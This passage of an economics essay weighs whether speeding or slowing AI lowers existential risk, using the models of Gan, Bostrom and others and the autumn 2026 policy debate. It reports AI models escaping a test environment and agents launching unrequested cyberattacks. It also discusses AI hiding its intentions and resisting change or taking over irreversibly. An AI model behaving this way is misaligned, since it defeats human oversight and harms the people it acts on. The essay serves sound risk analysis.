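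The last row measures the value of the long-run future in years of the whole world's present well-being, using Clancy's more realistic model of health. It includes only the years after some upheaval, such as transformative AI, has made past trends useless for prediction. He puts the chance of such an upheaval at 2% a year.

Both groups' forecasts of ordinary deaths are well below the threshold, so faster science would clearly be worthwhile if extinction were impossible. The risk of extinction changes this result under the experts' forecasts, because many people would value humanity's long-run future at more than 95 years of present well-being. Under the superforecasters' estimates, only someone who expected a very long or very rich future would want to slow science.

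Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Participants who were better at predicting what others would say tended to give lower risk estimates, and those who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of asteroid and volcano disasters, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees even odds that the necessary science already exists, in which case slowing down would not delay the danger. If it doesn't, he sees even odds that faster science would end the danger sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

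He does not multiply that 6% chance by the harm it would involve, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. A rough calculation with his figures suggests that the expected harm would outweigh the benefits if the long-run future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present well-being. But he also gives a 6% chance that faster science lowers the risk, and the two might largely cancel out. The choice then depends on whether science helps to end the dangerous period as well as begin it.

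Some evidence suggests that faster science helps to end the dangerous period. About 5% of new scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of people rises to 0.41% in the 2030s and 2040s and then falls to 0.13%. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 14 experts. If something else ends the danger, such as AI that advances independently of academic science, faster science would only lengthen the dangerous period.

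Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies, and giving more weight to faster science. This makes sense where the two goals can be separated. He makes an exception for fields with unusually obvious dangers, such as research that makes viruses more transmissible or deadly.

### Acceleration and regulation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for speed less cautiously in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He thinks that societies must grow or die, that technology is the main source of growth, and that slowing AI will cost lives it could have saved. He counts "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas that have demoralized society.

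Andreessen is right that delaying AI can lead to preventable deaths, but that doesn't show that developing it quickly is safe. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to no more expected deaths among people alive today than a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the chance of immediate extinction. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points, but Andreessen's argument doesn't address whether it would.

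Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their paper does not support leaving risky technology unregulated. In their main simulation, faster technological progress combined with very strict safety policy improves the odds of survival.

Not all of their popular supporters reject regulation either. Faster, Please! warns that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", but it also presents Aschenbrenner's proposals for tighter security at AI labs, government oversight and an international regime to prevent the spread of dangerous AI. It argues that rich societies can solve problems as they arise, and quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who said that people who must know in advance how everything will turn out "cannot do anything at all".

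Leigh explains in his Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, why extinction is different from mistakes that people can recover from. Economies rebuild after wars and recessions, and governments can repeal bad policies, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

Leigh doesn't oppose growth. He notes that early cities and factories raised death rates, but that richer societies later built better sanitation, health systems and workplaces. He worries that dangerous capabilities will outpace defense, and he warns that a policy that looks efficient can be reckless if governments underestimate the risk. He reads the January 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as showing that faster growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection. He therefore wants countries to invest in what he calls survival capital, including monitoring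 systems, scientific safeguards and international agreements.

He also says that a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has done much worse than its national accounts indicate. How much worse depends on how heavily society discounts the future. With Jones's value of life and a curvature of 1.5, doubling consumption raises well-being by about 10%. If the hazard rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% a year and society discounts the future at 1% a year, the expected value of the future falls by about 8%, so the gain and loss roughly cancel. Without discounting, the expected value of the future falls by half, while the gain in well-being is still about 10%.

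## What the results imply for speeding up or slowing AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns an acceleration of all technology, which brings dangers, protections and incomes forward together. Speeding up or slowing down AI alone would change the order of developments, so the proof does not show whether either would lower risk. In the three-stage example, bringing only the dangerous technology forward lowered the chance of survival.

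AI could also be the technology that ends the dangerous period. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If it removed every other existential risk, getting it a year later would add one more year of those risks, or about 0.1 percentage points at the rate assumed for today. The delay would improve the odds of long-run survival if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

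This is a low bar, but a delay that buys no safety at all still fails to clear it.

### Danger that outruns income

In the planner's model of safety spending, a single index of technology raises both the danger and the consumption that people could give up to reduce it. AI could increase the danger much faster than potential consumption. If AI's danger rose by 10% in a year when potential consumption rose by 2%, the exponent α, which links danger to technology, would be almost 5. The planner can offset the danger in the long run only if α is smaller than β, the exponent on safety spending. The main simulation sets β at 2, so danger would have to grow less than twice as fast as potential consumption.

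Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios to 2030 as illustrations, not forecasts. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. By then it does 4% of the economy's tasks and has made GDP 1.6% larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

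The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. They point out that becoming "10 times richer in 15 years" would take growth of 16.6% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts expected American growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, even if AI capabilities progressed extremely rapidly by 2030.

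Each growth rate implies a limit on how fast the danger can rise before the planner's safety spending fails to keep up:

| Growth of potential consumption | Fastest growth of danger that the planner can offset |
|---|---|
| 2.4% a year (United States, 2025) | 4.9% a year |
| 3.5% a year (survey, rapid AI progress) | 7.1% a year |
| 16.6% a year (tenfold in 15 years) | 36% a year |

Nobody knows how fast the danger from AI is growing. But the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures Gan cites. If danger rose with only the tenth root of that computing power, it would grow by about 15% a year, and the economy would have to grow by more than 7% a year to pay for enough safety.

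In the modest scenario, an economy 1.6% larger lowers the hazard rate by only about 0.6% for a planner who already spends on safety. A 3% rise in the danger would cancel that reduction.

AI capabilities may not turn into income, partly because production depends on its slowest steps. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a paper on these "weak links" by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI raises output by only about 4% by 2040. If making a product takes two equally long tasks and AI makes one of them instant, output can at most double.

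Some dangerous projects have weak links too. A terrorist with an excellent AI adviser still has to grow a pathogen in a laboratory. An AI system that its developer can no longer control faces no such bottleneck, because it can cause harm without first spreading through the economy. People who expect powerful AI and little growth therefore have the least reason to rely on growth to pay for protection against AI.

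Very fast growth would weaken this objection, because the money would arrive in the same years as the danger, but it would still take time to train inspectors, negotiate treaties and test methods of control, however much money is available. According to Axios, Anton Korinek, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, expects the next year or two to show how quickly capabilities are improving and how quickly firms are adopting them. If capabilities are improving much faster than firms are adopting them, danger is probably growing faster than income.

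### Time at a level, or each advance

Whether slowing AI lowers risk also depends on the kind of risk. A deployed model poses state risk because every month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model poses transition risk because nobody yet knows its properties.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so evidence has to come from near misses. If serious incidents cluster during each new model's testing and first weeks of use and then become rare, most of the risk is transition risk. If a model causes as many incidents in its twelfth month as in its first, with the same amount of use, most of the risk is state risk. Periods with fewer releases would help to separate the two, because only transition risk would fall with the number of releases.

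The best-known incident of 2026 doesn't fit neatly into either transition risk or state risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one newly released and the other a more capable, unreleased research system, had broken out of an isolated internal test environment. The timing suggests transition risk, since both systems were new. But if nobody had noticed the weakness, the company could have run the same models in the same environment for another year, with the same chance of an escape each day.

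A year without near misses would also be weak evidence of safety, because a system capable of hiding its intentions might cause no incidents until it could succeed. Running ten times as many copies of a model would probably raise state risk too, even though its capabilities are unchanged.

It can be easier to withdraw a dangerous AI model than to get rid of nuclear weapons. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers and return to an older one, but it can't do this once it has published the model for others to download. A halt to AI development would therefore leave much less state risk behind if developers still controlled the most dangerous models.

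### An 18-month scenario

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* contains the most detailed model of these two risks for AI. It covers what forecasters call a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

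The hazard rate in the model is

λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly state hazard of the current model, and k is the hazard of each unit of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards by the same proportion.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group judges that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. It also judges that the chance would fall to about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance by the same amount, and calculates how productive safety research must be for this to be true.

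The monthly 8.3% cut in later hazard given earlier compounds over the 12-month pause to a fall of 64%, from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds only about 0.018, because the first model in the scenario is not very dangerous. The total of 0.511 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the 40% figure as an input and used the model to work out what it implies, so it is not a prediction.

Gan's formula can also give results for other cases. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75% and assumes that computing power doesn't grow during the pause:

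| Safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| As productive as Gan's fit | 40% | 18% |
| Half as productive | 57% | 41% |
| Useless | 75.7% | 76.4% |

If research does nothing, a pause only adds exposure to the first model, as in the level-only model, so risk rises slightly.

Growing computing power reverses even that result. In Gan's scenario it quadruples in a year, so a lab that has paused resumes with far more of it and moves faster through the dangerous later stages. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 0.028 of hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even with no safety progress. The benefit comes entirely from the later acceleration, so it would shrink or disappear if rapid progress made each step more dangerous. People who warn that a pause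 would store up computing power for a sudden rush fear this danger.

Slowing down gradually works less well than pausing when research is useless. In the model, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% stretches the takeoff period to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points. Making researchers use AI models that are 21 months old raises the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time falls near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

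The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Pausing for ordinary safety research helps less as development goes on, and after month 15.9 it raises the risk. By then the lab has a dangerous model, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

### How much depends on the judgments

These results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that most of the danger comes in the last three months. Under that assumption, research has to remove only 0.17% of later hazard a month for an early pause to be worthwhile. If the hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the threshold would be about 2.7% a month if half of it were state hazard and 5.4% if all of it were. The 5.4% threshold is not far below the fitted 8.3%.

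The fitted figure is uncertain too. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan varies the judgment about the pause. Assuming that the pause leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe gives a monthly reduction in hazard of 5.8%, and assuming a 30% chance gives 11%. No one has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so the range shows only how much the figure depends on that judgment.

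The 75% figure is higher than most published estimates. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If research were as productive as in the scenario, the 12-month pause would lower a 10% risk from full-speed development to 3.8%, and a 1% risk to about 0.4%. Even that 0.6-point reduction is several times the 0.1 points of other risk that a year's delay might add. For long-run survival, the productivity of safety research and the risk added by waiting matter more than whether the starting risk is 75% or 1%.

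The model also leaves out one risk of waiting. Its state hazard depends on the capability of the best AI system, not on how many copies are running. If computing power quadrupled during a year-long pause, developers could run four times as many copies, but the model's state hazard would not rise.

### Learning first and developing afterwards

People who propose slowing AI usually promise to limit both the danger and the delay. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the risk at, for example, 1% per company per month. It also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan asks when a government can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

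In the scenario, hazard is capped at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so it must be halved almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power in safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff period and the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both the cap and the delay limit.

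The policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay comes close to that limit:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and leaves its capabilities unchanged.
2. It then follows its original development path exactly one year late. Because total computing power has quadrupled, this takes one eighth of the total instead of half.
3. The other seven eighths goes to safety research until the takeoff period ends.

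A pause that devotes far more computing power to safety works if research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted estimate. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the fitted productivity, it is 2%. An ordinary pause loses the same number of months but leaves a 40% chance, so nearly all the extra protection comes from the additional computing power.

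Customers get no AI services for 30 months, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years and 13% of the value over five years. The five-year loss looks small because services grow so fast that most of their value comes after month 30. If research is as productive as the fit implies, a version that spends 7.5 months learning reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%, but it leaves an 8% risk.

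A company would struggle to follow the main version. It would have no paying customers for two and a half years, yet in the model its computing power keeps doubling every six months. Someone else, probably a government, would have to pay for the computing power.

The policy also relies on early safety lessons still holding for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless over the takeoff period, the learning year would help much less, and the lab's research would have to be more productive than the fitted estimate. Such a loss might well happen, since methods for controlling a system that writes software may not work on one that is better than its overseers at everything.

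Capping the monthly hazard is a weak safeguard by itself, since a hazard that stayed at the cap for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard stays far below the cap for most of that time and reaches it only at the end.

### Pausing early or pausing late

Bostrom (2026) recommends nearly the opposite timing, moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and he says in a note on the paper that he set aside the question of which timing would minimize existential risk.

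Bostrom's simplest calculation compares life expectancies. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk, and his later models add diminishing returns to longer life and the option of waiting for safer systems.

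Waiting brings down the risk of the launch, but some people die before they can benefit. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate now, m₁ for the rate after a successful launch, and s for the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of disaster. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when that chance has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the formula gives:

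| Yearly fall in the chance of disaster | Chance at which to launch | Best wait if the chance is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 3% | 44% | 4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 40% | 5% | 5 years |
| 64% | 2% | 3 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work achieves a moderate amount. When it achieves little, waiting isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it achieves a great deal, a short wait is enough.

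The last row matches the productivity in Gan's scenario. If that rate of progress continued and the starting risk were 75%, the best delay under Bostrom's criterion would be almost four years, much longer than the one year Gan allows for a rival to catch up. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore favor a long pause, if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply.

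A death rate of 1 in 40 a year also overstates the harm of a short wait, because the actual rate is about 0.75%, less than a third of that. If the risk of disaster falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when that risk reaches about 6% using the actual death rate, compared with 19% using 1 in 40.

Bostrom favors a late pause because he expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have the actual system to study. He models safety progress as very fast for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes available, fast for about a year, slower for several years, and very slow for a long time after that. In many of his cases, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. The pause should be shorter if near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous in the meantime.

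In Gan's model, if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is 27% with the later pause and 30% with an immediate one. More productive research alone doesn't move the best date, because waiting leaves the earlier stages of development less protected.

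The two also differ on how dangerous it is to possess the system without deploying it. Bostrom's basic model adds no danger from AI during the pause. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate reaches 1.2 a month by the end of full-speed development. Half of that is state hazard, which remains when development stops, so a lab that stopped there would face about a 45% chance of catastrophe within the first month. Pausing late makes sense only if developers can safely contain a finished system, and the escapes in OpenAI's tests are a reason to doubt that they can.

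It may be better to base an AI system's launch date on test results than to fix it in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time safety work has lowered its risk by another 20%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failed test.

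Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo reach a related conclusion in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which shows, as Gan summarizes it, that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. The regulator in their model is uncertain about how the evidence will arrive, while the regulator in Gan's is uncertain about how much protection research will produce. An adaptive limit needs some warning before a catastrophe, so it suits state risk better than a single step that is either harmless or fatal.

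### Racing companies

In the models discussed so far, one decision-maker sets the pace. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models competing companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

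If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected payoff for the company that reaches AGI turns from positive to negative. The companies race anyway, presumably because each would be worse off if a rival got there first.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it raises the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe on one side of the critical number of companies and lowers it on the other. The same boom in investment can therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. This makes it hard to generalize about growth and AI risk, because a richer world gives AI companies more money, and whether they spend it on safety depends on how many rivals they have.

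A government may therefore be able to lower risk without setting the pace of AI development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to make binding commitments, and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Mergers would also concentrate great power in fewer hands, which is a different kind of danger.

### Values that people can't change later

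The existential risk Kuznets curve requires a society that can still change course when it becomes rich enough to care about the risk. Growiec and Prettner worry that an AI's values could be fixed before then. They expect transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, to take over the main decisions. Companies that keep slow human decision-makers would lose to companies that don't, and an AI pursuing almost any open-ended goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist being changed. They expect the takeover to be irreversible, so the AI's goals must already be compatible with human flourishing when it happens.

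If they are right, safety spending planned for after the takeover is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner list five estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, ranging from 2027 to 2047. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the planner starts spending on safety in about 25 years, later than all five.

A planner who foresaw the takeover would start preparing sooner, but real governments tend to respond to dangers they have already seen. For them, speeding up AI leaves less time before the takeover without bringing forward the wealth or experience that would have prompted them to act.

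The same lock-in could end the time of perils if the AI permanently shared human goals. Nearly all the remaining risk would then lie in a single step, and the size of that risk would depend on how much work people had done beforehand.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, heads of the leading AI companies were publicly discussing whether to slow down. Dario Amodei (2026), head of Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risk can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face.

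He proposed slowing AI development, not halting it. His plan would place independent evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work.

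That claim holds only if safety research is productive, its lessons carry over to later models, and present models are safe enough to live with during the wait. On Gan's figures, one extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and a second lowers it to 18%. If safety research achieves little, however, the extra years are worth almost nothing. Amodei thinks current models are an excellent source of insight into how to build AI well. Gan calls a similar argument of his a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on.

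In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Jones's models of AI and growth assume such a fixed probability.

**Keeping the option open.** An earlier letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked in July for tools to help the world slow development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of its signers didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. This position assumes the least about risk, only that slowing down might one day be useful and that people would recognize the day in time. Gan's scenario suggests that recognizing it could be hard, because the hazard rate passes the cap only in month 13 of 18, and less than three months later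 an ordinary pause does more harm than good.

**Withholding finished models.** Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would help if the danger comes mainly from public use, but it would not reduce the risk of training stronger systems or of using them inside the company. One of the two models that escaped in OpenAI's tests had never been released.

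Some critics think slowing down is far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which Bostrom discusses as the main alternative to his own view, because they believe a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. A ban would remove that transition risk while it lasted. But during a century-long ban, humanity would face a risk of about 10% from other dangers at today's assumed rate, which is worth accepting only if the ban lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

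*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This is an argument about existential risk only if a rival's victory would be a permanent disaster, worse than losing control of AI. The argument also requires that speed preserves the lead. If the US and its rival speed up equally, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time for safety work.

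The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Chip restrictions lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time for a pause, but they also give China a reason to distrust any agreement to slow down.

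That lead limits how much a one-sided slowdown can achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that it allows about one year of delay, while Amodei hopes for one or two. Unless American companies could lengthen their lead, they would need China's cooperation to delay for a second year.
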